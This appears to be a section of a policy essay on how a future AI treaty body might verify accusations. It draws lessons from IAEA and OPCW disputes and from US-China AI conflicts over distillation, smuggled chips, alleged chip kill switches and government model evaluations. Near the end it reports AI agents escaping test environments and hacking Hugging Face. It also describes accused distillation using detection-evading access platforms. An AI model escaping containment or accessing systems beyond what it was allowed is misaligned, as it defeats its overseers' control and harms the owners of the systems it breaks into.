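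Independent checks can make the reports useful again. If inspectors could confirm 80% of the true reports and confirmed only 1% of the invented ones, a confirmed report would have an 88% chance of being true. Paying the reward only after confirmation would also discourage people from inventing reports. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has run such a programme for an AI treaty.

A check has to test the violation itself, as the lead-up to the Iraq war shows. An Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball, who was seeking asylum in Germany, told German intelligence that Iraq had built mobile factories for biological weapons. He had worked at the site he described, so he could supply accurate details about it. The Germans passed on his reports but did not let American officers question him before the war. Secretary of State Colin Powell nevertheless presented the mobile factories to the Security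 Council as fact in February 2003. In 2011, Curveball told *The Guardian* that he had made them up.

A dismissed engineer could falsely accuse an AI company of a secret run. The engineer would know the layout of the data centre, the names of the managers and the number of chips, and inspectors could confirm all of this without learning whether the run took place. They would need evidence that the engineer could not have supplied, such as power readings from the weeks in question or a re-run of the jobs in the register. An honest employee who sees only part of a large job might also mistake a permitted run for a forbidden one.

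Confidentiality makes accusations harder to check. Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect whistleblowers from governments that want to silence them, and in some countries a whistleblower who is exposed could go to prison. But an accused company cannot look for the records that would clear it unless it knows the date and building in the whistleblower's report. If the monitoring body reveals those details, the company may be able to identify the whistleblower.

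## How governing bodies turn technical reports into verdicts

A suspicion may start with a sensor, a tremor or an informant, but somebody has to decide whether the state broke the agreement. In existing organisations, inspectors establish the facts and governments vote on what to do about them. Governments can therefore reach an unfair verdict even when the inspectors' report is accurate, and a state can dismiss a fair verdict as political because governments voted on it.

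### Who decides

Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a committee of 35 governments. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it and must report the matter to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not correct the problem, the Board can cut off technical assistance, and the full membership can suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds vote. The Security Council decides on sanctions and force, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

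The IAEA's staff may not take instructions from any government, but its governors are diplomats who vote as their governments tell them. The outgoing Board picks 13 members of the next one, mainly the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the agency's member states elect the other 22. An AI body that copied this rule would always have American and Chinese governors, even when one of those countries was accused.

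The Board can find non-compliance by a simple majority of votes cast, and abstentions do not count. In June 2011, for example, it found Syria in non-compliance over a suspected secret reactor by 17 votes to 6, although fewer than half of its members voted in favor.

The Board can also report a state to the Security Council without proof of cheating. Under the standard safeguards agreement, it only has to find that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. States can take most disputes about the agreement to arbitration, but not a dispute about this finding. In the running case, a similar rule would let a board report a state because of 75 million unexplained chip-hours, and much of the public would take the report to mean that the state had cheated.

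The OPCW has stricter voting rules. Its Executive Council of 41 governments needs the votes of two-thirds of all its members, or 28, to make a substantive decision, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The conference of all member states decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of those voting. It can suspend a violator's rights and bring grave cases to the United Nations.

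In 2018, the OPCW's member states voted 82 to 24 to let its investigators identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Governments decide how to respond to the findings but do not vote on whether they are correct, which keeps alliances out of the findings. This also gives a government that dislikes a finding more reason to discredit the investigators, because it cannot reject the finding by a vote.

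### Iran in 2005

In November 2003, ElBaradei reported to the IAEA's Board that Iran had failed for many years to declare nuclear imports and experiments, including work on uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for reactors or bombs. The Board deplored these failures but did not call them non-compliance. Iran had just promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment.

In August 2005, Iran restarted a plant that prepares uranium for enrichment. The next month, the Board found that the failures listed in the 2003 report constituted non-compliance. It changed its position mainly because Iran's deal with the Europeans had collapsed. The evidence about the failures was almost two years old, and restarting the plant under inspection did not itself break the safeguards agreement.

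At a press conference that day, ElBaradei said that he had reported breaches and that it was up to the Board to judge whether they amounted to non-compliance (IAEA, *Transcript of the Director General's Press Statement on Iran*, 2005). He regretted that the governors had not reached their usual consensus but called the decision valid because "this is parliamentary democracy".

The IAEA Board adopted its 2005 resolution on Iran's non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, according to the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards* (2005). Russia, China, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa were among those abstaining. Russia objected to ambiguous assessments in the text and pointed to the progress Iran had made in correcting its omissions, according to its *Press Release Regarding Adoption by IAEA Board of Governors of Resolution* (2005). The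 Board set no date for involving the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures*. In February 2006, it voted 27 to 3 to involve the Council.

Politics therefore affected when, and perhaps whether, the Board used the word "non-compliance". But Iran had admitted much of the undeclared work, so the breaches were real.

### South Korea's undeclared experiments

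Critics of the Board often compare Iran's treatment with South Korea's. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes unreported nuclear work by South Korean scientists. In 1982, they separated a small amount of plutonium from irradiated uranium. During the 1980s, they made about 154 kilograms of uranium metal. In 2000, they used lasers to enrich uranium, producing only 200 milligrams. The enrichment averaged 10% and reached a maximum of 77%, while bomb designers usually want about 90%.

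South Korea was not open about this at first. Inspectors found two particles containing plutonium in samples taken at a Seoul laboratory in 1997 and began asking about them in 1999, but the government acknowledged the experiment only in March 2004. It refused to let inspectors visit the laser centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003, and when it did let them in, it did not allow them to take samples. It disclosed the laser enrichment in August 2004, after accepting a stricter inspection agreement called the Additional Protocol, and said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. From then on, it gave inspectors access to people, records and equipment.

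In November 2004, the IAEA Board called South Korea's failure to report these activities a matter of "serious concern" but did not find non-compliance. The governors noted that the quantities of nuclear material were not significant, that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and that South Korea was cooperating (IAEA, 2004). Seoul had lobbied hard to avoid referral to the Security Council, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004).

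In Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009), the journalist Gareth Porter argues that the agency held South Korea and Iran to different standards when it reported on both in the same week of November 2004. He notes that South Korea used 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium in its laser experiments and Iran used 8. Porter argues that South Korea had by then admitted to every kind of violation that inspectors had found in Iran.

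The Iranian and South Korean cases were less similar than that comparison suggests. Iran had secretly imported almost two tonnes of uranium compounds from China, tested centrifuges with some of it, and started to build an industrial enrichment plant. As of November 2004, the Board had found neither country in non-compliance. The cases diverged in September 2005, when the Board made that finding against Iran. The IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005) shows that South Korea was one of the 22 governments that voted for it.

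But the Board's reasons for leniency do not fit well with its past decisions. In 1992, it reported Romania to the Security Council because scientists there had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. It did so even though the amount was tiny, the work had stopped, and Romania's new government had asked for the investigation. By that standard, South Korea was also in non-compliance.

Porter's charge therefore has some merit against the South Korea decision, which was too lenient, but it does not clear Iran. The Board could have been consistent by finding both countries in non-compliance and responding to each differently. It had done almost exactly this with Libya in March 2004. After Libya gave up a secret weapons programme, the Board found it in non-compliance, praised its cooperation, and reported the case to the Security Council for information only. An AI body could likewise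 record every undeclared training run above the threshold as a breach, then consider size, intent and cooperation when deciding how to respond.

### The June 2025 report and resolution

In November 2024, the IAEA's Board of Governors asked the agency for a full assessment of old questions about Iran. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, summarised the answer in June 2025 in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*. He said that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, three sites that Iran had never declared. He also said that Iran had given no technically credible explanation and had tried to clean up the sites.

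The IAEA measured the particles, but it inferred what Iran did at the sites from many sources. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) describes these inferences site by site. The agency assessed that Iran ran a pilot plant for processing uranium at Varamin and tested full-scale explosive systems of the kind used in nuclear weapons at Marivan in 2003. At Lavisan-Shian, Iran used uranium metal to make devices that would start a bomb's chain reaction, and it later stored leftover equipment at Turquzabad. Some of the metal came from about 10 kilograms that Iran had never declared, and the agency could not tell whether Iran had used it up, mixed it with declared material or still had it.

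Grossi concluded that the sites belonged to a structured nuclear programme that Iran had carried out in secret until the early 2000s. But the report also found "no credible indications" of such a programme continuing, a point that the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* calls critical. Quoting only one of these conclusions could make Iran look either innocent or close to having a bomb.

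On 12 June, the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, and two members were unable to vote, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The resolution, which Reuters published in part, is narrower than many people later assumed. The governors based the finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and sites. They also found that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, but they did not find that any had. They postponed reporting Iran to the Security Council and supported the talks then under way between Iran and the United States.

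The finding looks well supported on the ground the Board chose. Iran owed inspectors an explanation of the uranium and had not given one that fitted the evidence.

### Iran's charge of bias

In the *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which the IAEA circulated to all its members, Iran had already rejected Grossi's report point by point, though some of its objections are much stronger than others.

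Iran argued that the agency had settled the questions about Lavisan-Shian in 2004 and that the Board had ended its inquiry into past weapons work in 2015, so the agency was reopening closed cases. The Arms Control Association finds this unconvincing. The 2015 decision ended an investigation into what Iran had once tried to build, but Iran must still account for nuclear material it never declared, however old.

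Iran also complained that the main accusations came from Israel, which it calls its arch-enemy and accuses of forging documents. The agency did use information from other governments, and the forged letters about Iraq and Niger showed why a body that relies on a hostile state's files should be wary. But inspectors went to the sites in Iran and found uranium in their own samples, so that evidence does not depend on whether Israel is honest. The reconstruction of particular explosive tests in 2003 probably depends much more on outside documents, so it is easier to doubt.

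Iran attributed the uranium particles to sabotage and said that supporting documents might follow. Somebody would have had to plant processed uranium at several places without being noticed. Sabotage would not explain why Iran demolished buildings at Marivan after the inspectors asked to visit, though Iran blamed scrap-metal scavengers for some of that damage.

Iran's strongest complaint about procedure is that inspectors had never raised several of the report's accusations with it, including the claims about uranium metal and bomb components at Lavisan-Shian. If that is true, the agency should have asked for an answer before sending its conclusions to the Board, even if the answer would have changed nothing. The agency also had a grievance about procedure. According to Albright and colleagues, it had conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained the agency's confidential documents, including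 questions that inspectors planned to ask.

Albright and colleagues, by contrast, think the report understates the weapons work that continued after 2003, and they wanted the Board to refer Iran to the Security Council at once. Criticism from both sides is hard to reconcile with Iran's claim that the agency simply wrote what the country's enemies wanted, though it does not show that the report is accurate.

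### The Israeli attack

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June, the day after the vote, and the United States joined on 22 June. The Jerusalem Post reported that the Iranian foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, accused Grossi of betrayal and said Israel had used the resolution as a pretext. Grossi answered on CNN that the agency's report "could hardly be a basis for military action", according to News Sniffer's *UN watchdog report 'hardly' justification for attack on Iran*. He added that the IAEA had no indication of a systematic Iranian programme to build a nuclear weapon. Baghaei replied that Grossi had said this too late.

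The order of events does not show that the resolution caused the attack. On the day of the vote, UN News (2025) was already reporting rumours of an imminent Israeli strike, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu later said that he had ordered the preparations in November 2024. The resolution may still have made the attack easier to defend in public, or affected its exact date, but no public evidence settles whether it did.

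Israel's use of the finding does not make it false either, because the bombing changed nothing about the uranium at Turquzabad. To justify an urgent attack, Israel needed evidence that Iran was building a bomb, and the agency had not supplied any. The Arms Control Association had warned before the vote that censuring Iran during negotiations could increase the risk of conflict. That was a good reason for the governors to consider waiting, but not for Grossi to change the report.

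Grossi had given the reassuring part of the assessment much less prominence than the alarming part. His summary to the governors on 9 June described the old programme and a stockpile of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. It left out the written report's finding that there were no signs of a continuing weapons programme. After the bombing, he put that finding first. An AI inspectorate would face the same choice about emphasis whenever it found an old violation and no current one, and it would be safer to give both conclusions equal prominence from the start.

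### Inspections in Iran since the attack

The IAEA stopped its verification work when the bombing began and decided at the end of June to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons, according to the agency's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement.

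Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on a way to resume inspections, and in October Grossi said that monitoring had partly restarted, according to Iran International's *Iran says Grossi's remarks paved way for US-Israeli attack* (2025). On 20 November, the Board demanded full compliance and information about the enriched uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement in response, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with more strikes on nuclear facilities.

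In June 2026, the Board ordered Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors check it (Dawn, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks*, 2026). On 9 September, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026). The resolution's sponsors said the statute had required the Board to do this since June 2025, but that the Board had repeatedly delayed to give Iran time (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). They also said Iran had allowed no access to any nuclear facility in the latest reporting period. Iran rejected the legal basis of the decision (bne IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026), and its first vice president, Mohammad Reza Aref, called the decision "the epitome of double standards", Rudaw reported.

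Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant later that month but no other facility. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that in November the agency again said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, and proposed gradual steps towards resuming inspections. Before the first attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and nobody outside Iran has been able to check where it is now. It contains about 264 kilograms of the fissile isotope, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's yardstick of 25 kilograms each.

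Iran's refusal to let inspectors in breaches its legal duty, whatever happened to the uranium. But the refusal is not good evidence that Iran is making a bomb, because a government that had lost facilities to air strikes might also hide its uranium to protect it from more strikes. The IAEA acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation. A similar attack on a data centre during an AI dispute could destroy the records needed to check the accusation.

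The Board has passed many resolutions on Iran, including five between June 2020 and November 2024. These were the votes on the two findings of non-compliance, the two referrals, and the two demands that followed the 2025 finding.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | Report to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
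| June 2025 | Non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Demand for compliance and information | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026 | Demand to declare enriched uranium | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026 | Report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The OPCW's Executive Council requires a two-thirds majority of all members, which would be 24 votes on a board of 35. Under that rule, only the referral of February 2006 would have passed out of these six decisions. The others might have gained a few more votes, because some governments abstain when they know a resolution will pass without them. A stricter rule would still make it harder to condemn an innocent state, but also easier for a guilty state with powerful allies to escape. For example, the two findings against Iran would have failed even though the breaches were real.

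The latest referral of Iran to the UN Security Council may have little practical effect. Russia and China both voted against it, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council*, and either can veto new measures. Both supported the 2006 referral, and the Council imposed sanctions before the end of that year.

### The Douma investigation

Syria's government denied findings by the OPCW too, but there the dispute included inspectors who disagreed with their own organisation.

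On 7 April 2018, during a government offensive against the rebel-held town of Douma, near Damascus, more than 40 people died in an apartment building with a yellow gas cylinder on its roof. Rebels and medical workers said that a helicopter had dropped chlorine. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites a week later, before inspectors had reached the building. As in the Yinhe case, governments acted first on their own intelligence, and the inspectors had to work while the dispute was already under way.

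The OPCW's fact-finding mission had to establish whether a chemical weapon had been used, but not who had used it. By the time the team entered Douma, two weeks after the attack, Syrian government and Russian forces controlled the town and the dead had been buried. In March 2019, the mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, had been used as a weapon.

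Two months later, an internal engineering assessment leaked. Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, had examined the cylinders and the damage around them and thought they were more likely to have been placed by hand than to have fallen from an aircraft. If so, the rebels might have staged the scene. The second dissenter, Brendan Whelan, had drafted the mission's first report. According to Transcend Media Service's *'Highly Protected'*, a sympathetic account, this draft included advice from German toxicologists who doubted that chlorine could have made the victims foam at the mouth so quickly. The account also says that senior officials replaced the draft with a version that wrongly claimed evidence of chemical weapons use, and that Whelan found out just in time to stop the new version's release.

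Russia and Syria had said from the beginning that the attack was staged, and they used the leaks to support that claim. Russia had taken residents of Douma to The Hague in April 2018 to say there had been no chemical attack, and in January 2020 it arranged for Henderson to address members of the Security Council by video. It also argued that only the Security Council could assign blame, which would have let Russia veto any finding of blame. It had used its veto in November 2017 to end an earlier inquiry by the UN and the OPCW that had blamed Syria for a sarin attack.

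The OPCW's director general, Fernando Arias, replied in February 2020, after an inquiry into the leaks. He said Henderson had played only a minor supporting role in the investigation and Whelan had left the organisation in August 2018, before the team did most of its analysis. In his view, both had incomplete information and could not accept that the evidence did not support their opinions. The OPCW had also consulted three outside engineering experts, who found the damage consistent with cylinders falling from the air.

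This answered much of the criticism, but the OPCW handled the dissent badly. It had told Henderson that his assessment concerned who was responsible, which was outside the mission's mandate. Yet the outside experts had studied the same cylinders, and the mission included their conclusions in its report. If the mission had published Henderson's calculations beside theirs and explained why it preferred theirs, the leak would have revealed nothing. Maté's *OPCW whistleblower calls out next phase of Syria's chemical weapons deception* presents the organisation's refusal to meet the dissenters as part of a cover-up.

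The dissent also became a much larger claim as others repeated it. Henderson had questioned how the cylinders arrived, and the toxicologists had raised questions about the symptoms. Critics then suggested that there might have been no chemical attack and that the rebels had staged the scene with dozens of bodies. Neither line of questioning establishes that, and a different explanation for the foam would still have to account for the chlorine compounds in the samples and the deaths of so many people in one building.

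In January 2023, a separate OPCW team, the Investigation and Identification Team, published the results of a two-year investigation. It drew on 70 environmental and medical samples, 66 witness statements, satellite images, simulations of the cylinders' fall and models of how the gas spread. The team examined the theory that the attack was staged and found no concrete information to support it. It concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people it could identify. Syria and Russia rejected the result and did not recognise the team's authority.

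"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court uses. But a UN human rights commission with its own investigators had also concluded in 2018 that the evidence pointed to a chlorine cylinder dropped by a helicopter. The finding is well supported by the public evidence, which gives little support to the theory that the attack was staged.

### Evidence since the fall of Assad

Rebels overthrew Syrian President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government promised to cooperate with the OPCW, whose fact-finding work there resumed in November 2025, according to the OPCW (2026). Inspectors have since found more than 70 undeclared rockets and bombs and ingredients for the nerve agent sarin, according to Statement. Assad's government had declared 26 chemical weapons sites, but information the OPCW has received suggests that more than 100 others may have been involved, according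 to Scoop's *Syria Signals Renewed Cooperation On Chemical Weapons Destruction*.

The finds show that Syria's former government lied to inspectors about its arsenal for a decade, so its denials about Douma now deserve less weight. But the finds do not independently confirm the finding on Douma, because a stock of sarin ingredients is little evidence of who dropped two chlorine cylinders there. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, an advocacy group, links recovered material to the sarin attacks on Ghouta in 2013 and Latamneh in 2017, but not to Douma.

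Witnesses can now speak more freely about Assad, and some medical workers from Douma have said that his government pressured them into denying the attack to investigators. This weakens the testimony that Russia presented in 2018, though witnesses may also feel pressure to say what the new government wants to hear. Arab News' *Assad forces injured 35 in 2016 chlorine attack* reports that in January 2026 the OPCW's investigators attributed another chlorine attack, at Kafr Zeita in 2016, to a government helicopter that dropped a similar yellow cylinder. That supports the claim that Assad's air force used this method, but each case still needs its own evidence.

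### Telling bias from an unwelcome result

Since innocent and guilty governments both complain of bias, outsiders can learn more from how the body treats other states in similar cases. The OPCW does fairly well by this measure. In October 2020, its fact-finding mission reported on two allegations in Syria, one against the government and one against its opponents, and said it could not establish in either case whether anyone had used chemical weapons. In 2024, its investigators blamed the Islamic State group for a mustard gas attack. Investigators who only wanted to condemn Assad would have had little reason to reach these conclusions.

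The IAEA's record is more mixed, because its Board excused South Korea for conduct similar to what it had reported in Romania. The inconsistency was in the Board's decisions. The agency's staff described South Korea's violations in as much detail as Iran's, and their report would have supported a finding of non-compliance. An accused state therefore can't show that the inspectors were inconsistent just by pointing to how the Board voted.

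Votes are a poor test of whether a report is accurate. If 20 of 35 governments would vote against an accused state whatever the inspectors wrote, a resolution will always pass, and its passing adds no evidence to the report. Votes that cross political lines can also mislead. India had good relations with Iran and still supported the 2005 finding against it, but India was also seeking a nuclear trade deal with the United States. Under an AI treaty, governments could agree before the first case how many missing chip-hours count as a breach. It would then be easier to see when a later decision broke that rule to excuse a friend or condemn a rival.

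Inspectors normally disagree in difficult cases, so if a report records no dissent, somebody may have removed it. The organisation should publish the minority's reasoning and answer it. If an AI inspectorate concludes from power readings that a site trained a secret model, but one of its engineers thinks a weather simulation is more likely, it should publish both analyses. The accused state would quote the engineer, but it could not claim that the analysis had been suppressed, and outside experts could judge whether the objection was sound.

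Others can replicate a finding only if they have access to the evidence. The OPCW sends samples to at least two independent laboratories. This can catch a laboratory's mistake but not contamination at the site. Iran's sabotage claim is about the site, so retesting the same particles would not resolve it. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as records of who had used the buildings. An AI case would be easier for outsiders to check if the inspectorate kept the raw sensor data and let a second team analyse it without knowing which country it came from.

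Later evidence can settle some disputes, but it may take years. In 2008, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in South Korea was in peaceful use, which suggests that the Board's leniency had not let a bomb programme continue. In Syria, the old government's weapons sites were opened only after a revolution. The evidence also has to concern the specific charge. North Korea did have a secret uranium programme, but the accusation about the tunnels at Kumchang-ri was still wrong.

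A finding can pass all these tests even if the body that made it treats the accused unfairly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) proposes questions about the institution instead, such as whether it gives public reasons that those affected could reasonably accept, and whether they can effectively challenge its decisions. The IAEA let Iran reply in writing and speak at the Board, but Iran could not appeal the finding to an independent tribunal. The lack of an appeal weakens the Board's right to have its verdict accepted, even though the inspectors were probably correct about the uranium.

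## Accusations over AI when no neutral body can judge them

When the United States and China accuse each other's AI companies, there are no inspectors to investigate, and often only the accuser has seen the evidence. Iran, by contrast, could answer a report that inspectors had written. No AI treaty exists, so these disputes are not about compliance with one, but a monitoring body would have to deal with the same accusers, companies and kinds of evidence.

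### Copied models

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic, to develop its own Kimi K3. Distilling a model means training another model on its answers. Kratsios did not object to companies distilling their own models, which they often do to make smaller versions. He alleged that Moonshot had built a platform that switched between several ways of accessing American models to avoid detection, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*.

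On 8 September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, widened the accusation. They alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of words) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of these companies' AI development.

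China's Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless and said distillation is common practice, including in the United States, according to Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The first response denies the facts, while the second implies that distillation would be acceptable even if the facts were true. Some experts also say distillation isn't theft, because nobody holds copyright in a model's output, as Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*. It can still breach the terms of use, which the American companies write themselves.

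Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*, but one of its employees had mocked the July accusation. The employee argued that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days. This defence is weaker than it sounds. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how Fable had been online earlier, until the US government temporarily blocked it. A developer can also add another model's answers in the last weeks of training.

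The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the outcome. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports more than 3.4 million exchanges between Moonshot and Anthropic's Claude models, which include Fable, and traces DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. The reported exchanges support the claim that Moonshot collected Claude's answers in bulk. But Anthropic published these findings in February, before it released Fable, so they cannot show that K3 learned from Fable.

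The number of exchanges doesn't show that distillation was the core of Moonshot's work either. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the 3.4 million exchanges would total 6.8 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of the 15.5 trillion that Moonshot used to train an earlier model, Kimi K2. This percentage does not refute the claim, because a small amount of well-chosen material can matter a great deal late in training.

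Users have reported that K3 introduces itself as Claude, and a study by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt found the same, according to *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In the post's own experiment, K3 did not adopt Claude's style when prompted as Claude. K3 could have learned to call itself Claude from conversations users posted online, so its answers don't show who collected the training material or how.

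Some dates in the advisory are hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have had later versions of V3 in mind or got the period slightly wrong, and a neutral examiner would have asked them about the discrepancy.

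Such an examiner could probably settle the Moonshot case by comparing Anthropic's logs with Moonshot's training data, but nobody has access to both. An American court could rule on the terms of use, but it could hardly force a company in Beijing to hand over its data. On the public evidence, Moonshot probably collected Claude's answers on a large scale. The claim about Fable is plausible but unproven, and the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development has the least support.

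### Smuggled chips and hidden functions

Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, NDTV reported. US export controls bar the sale of such chips to China. Renting time on them abroad was generally legal until November 2026, when a new US rule began to require licences for it. The claim about Thailand could therefore be true without Moonshot having broken any rule. Inspectors could test the claim that Moonshot acquired servers by searching its data centres, as they searched the *Yinhe*, but no agreement gives them access.

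American courts have settled some smuggling cases. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips. In December 2026, he told a Senate hearing that he now believed smuggling was happening, according to PBS News. Smuggling does happen, but a conviction over one shipment does not show that Moonshot received any of those chips.

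Beijing's accusation against Nvidia is that its chips could be tracked or shut down remotely after delivery. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American experts who had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature, and it told the company to explain the risk. It published no analysis showing such a function in an H20. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches. The suspicion had some basis, because members of the US Congress had proposed that spring to require location checks on exported chips.

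An independent laboratory could confirm China's accusation against Nvidia by finding a location-reporting function in the chips. It could not completely clear Nvidia, because a chip has billions of transistors and a later software update can change how it behaves. An AI monitoring body could easily revive this dispute if it tracked chips by having them report their location, because China has called that function a security risk.

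According to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. A backdoor is a weakness that somebody put there on purpose, but it can look identical in the code to an ordinary flaw, and a technical examination often cannot establish intent.

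### An American centre tests Chinese models

A US government centre tests AI models, including Chinese ones. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

In April 2026, the centre tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) explains the method, which comes from the theory of school exams. Each model i has an ability θ<sub>i</sub>, each task j has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

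p<sub>ij</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

The centre converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 3<sup>2.3</sup>, or about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving. The centre concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas DeepSeek had estimated a gap of about two months from its own tests.

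Both results can be reached honestly, because they depend on the choice of tests. DeepSeek equalled or beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks, but it clearly lost on hacking (32% to 46%) and abstract reasoning (46% to 63%). The centre gave each field equal weight, so its one hacking benchmark and one reasoning benchmark made up 40% of the result, while the three mathematics benchmarks together made up 20%. If every benchmark had counted equally, DeepSeek would probably have looked better.

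The centre took sensible precautions. It chose its tests before seeing the results, used the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It kept its own programming test secret so no developer could train a model on it, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the test.

Evaluators disagree about whether the gap is widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the centre found it was, while an independent index shows it holding steady. NDTV reported that Britain's AI Security Institute found the gap shrinking, to between four and seven months.

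The Decoder suggests that the American centre probably has a political agenda. The suspicion is reasonable, since NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists evaluating "adversary" systems and working to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards among the centre's official tasks. In June, Trump administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By November, the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials said in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

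The centre's website nevertheless lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in mid-June. If the centre publishes the weaknesses of Chinese models but keeps those of American models secret, readers cannot tell whether the American models have the same weaknesses.

A political motive does not make the measurements wrong, and some of the results favoured DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that earlier DeepSeek models lagged on cost, but CAISI later reported that V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Anyone can also download V4 and repeat the public tests, so this dispute is much easier to settle than the one about Fable, for which the evidence is in private logs.

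### The European Commission and the escaped agents

In Europe, a regulator can legally require AI companies to provide evidence. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Anthropic has disclosed that its own agents got out of test environments and into other systems. By October, the European Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, Euronews reported. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

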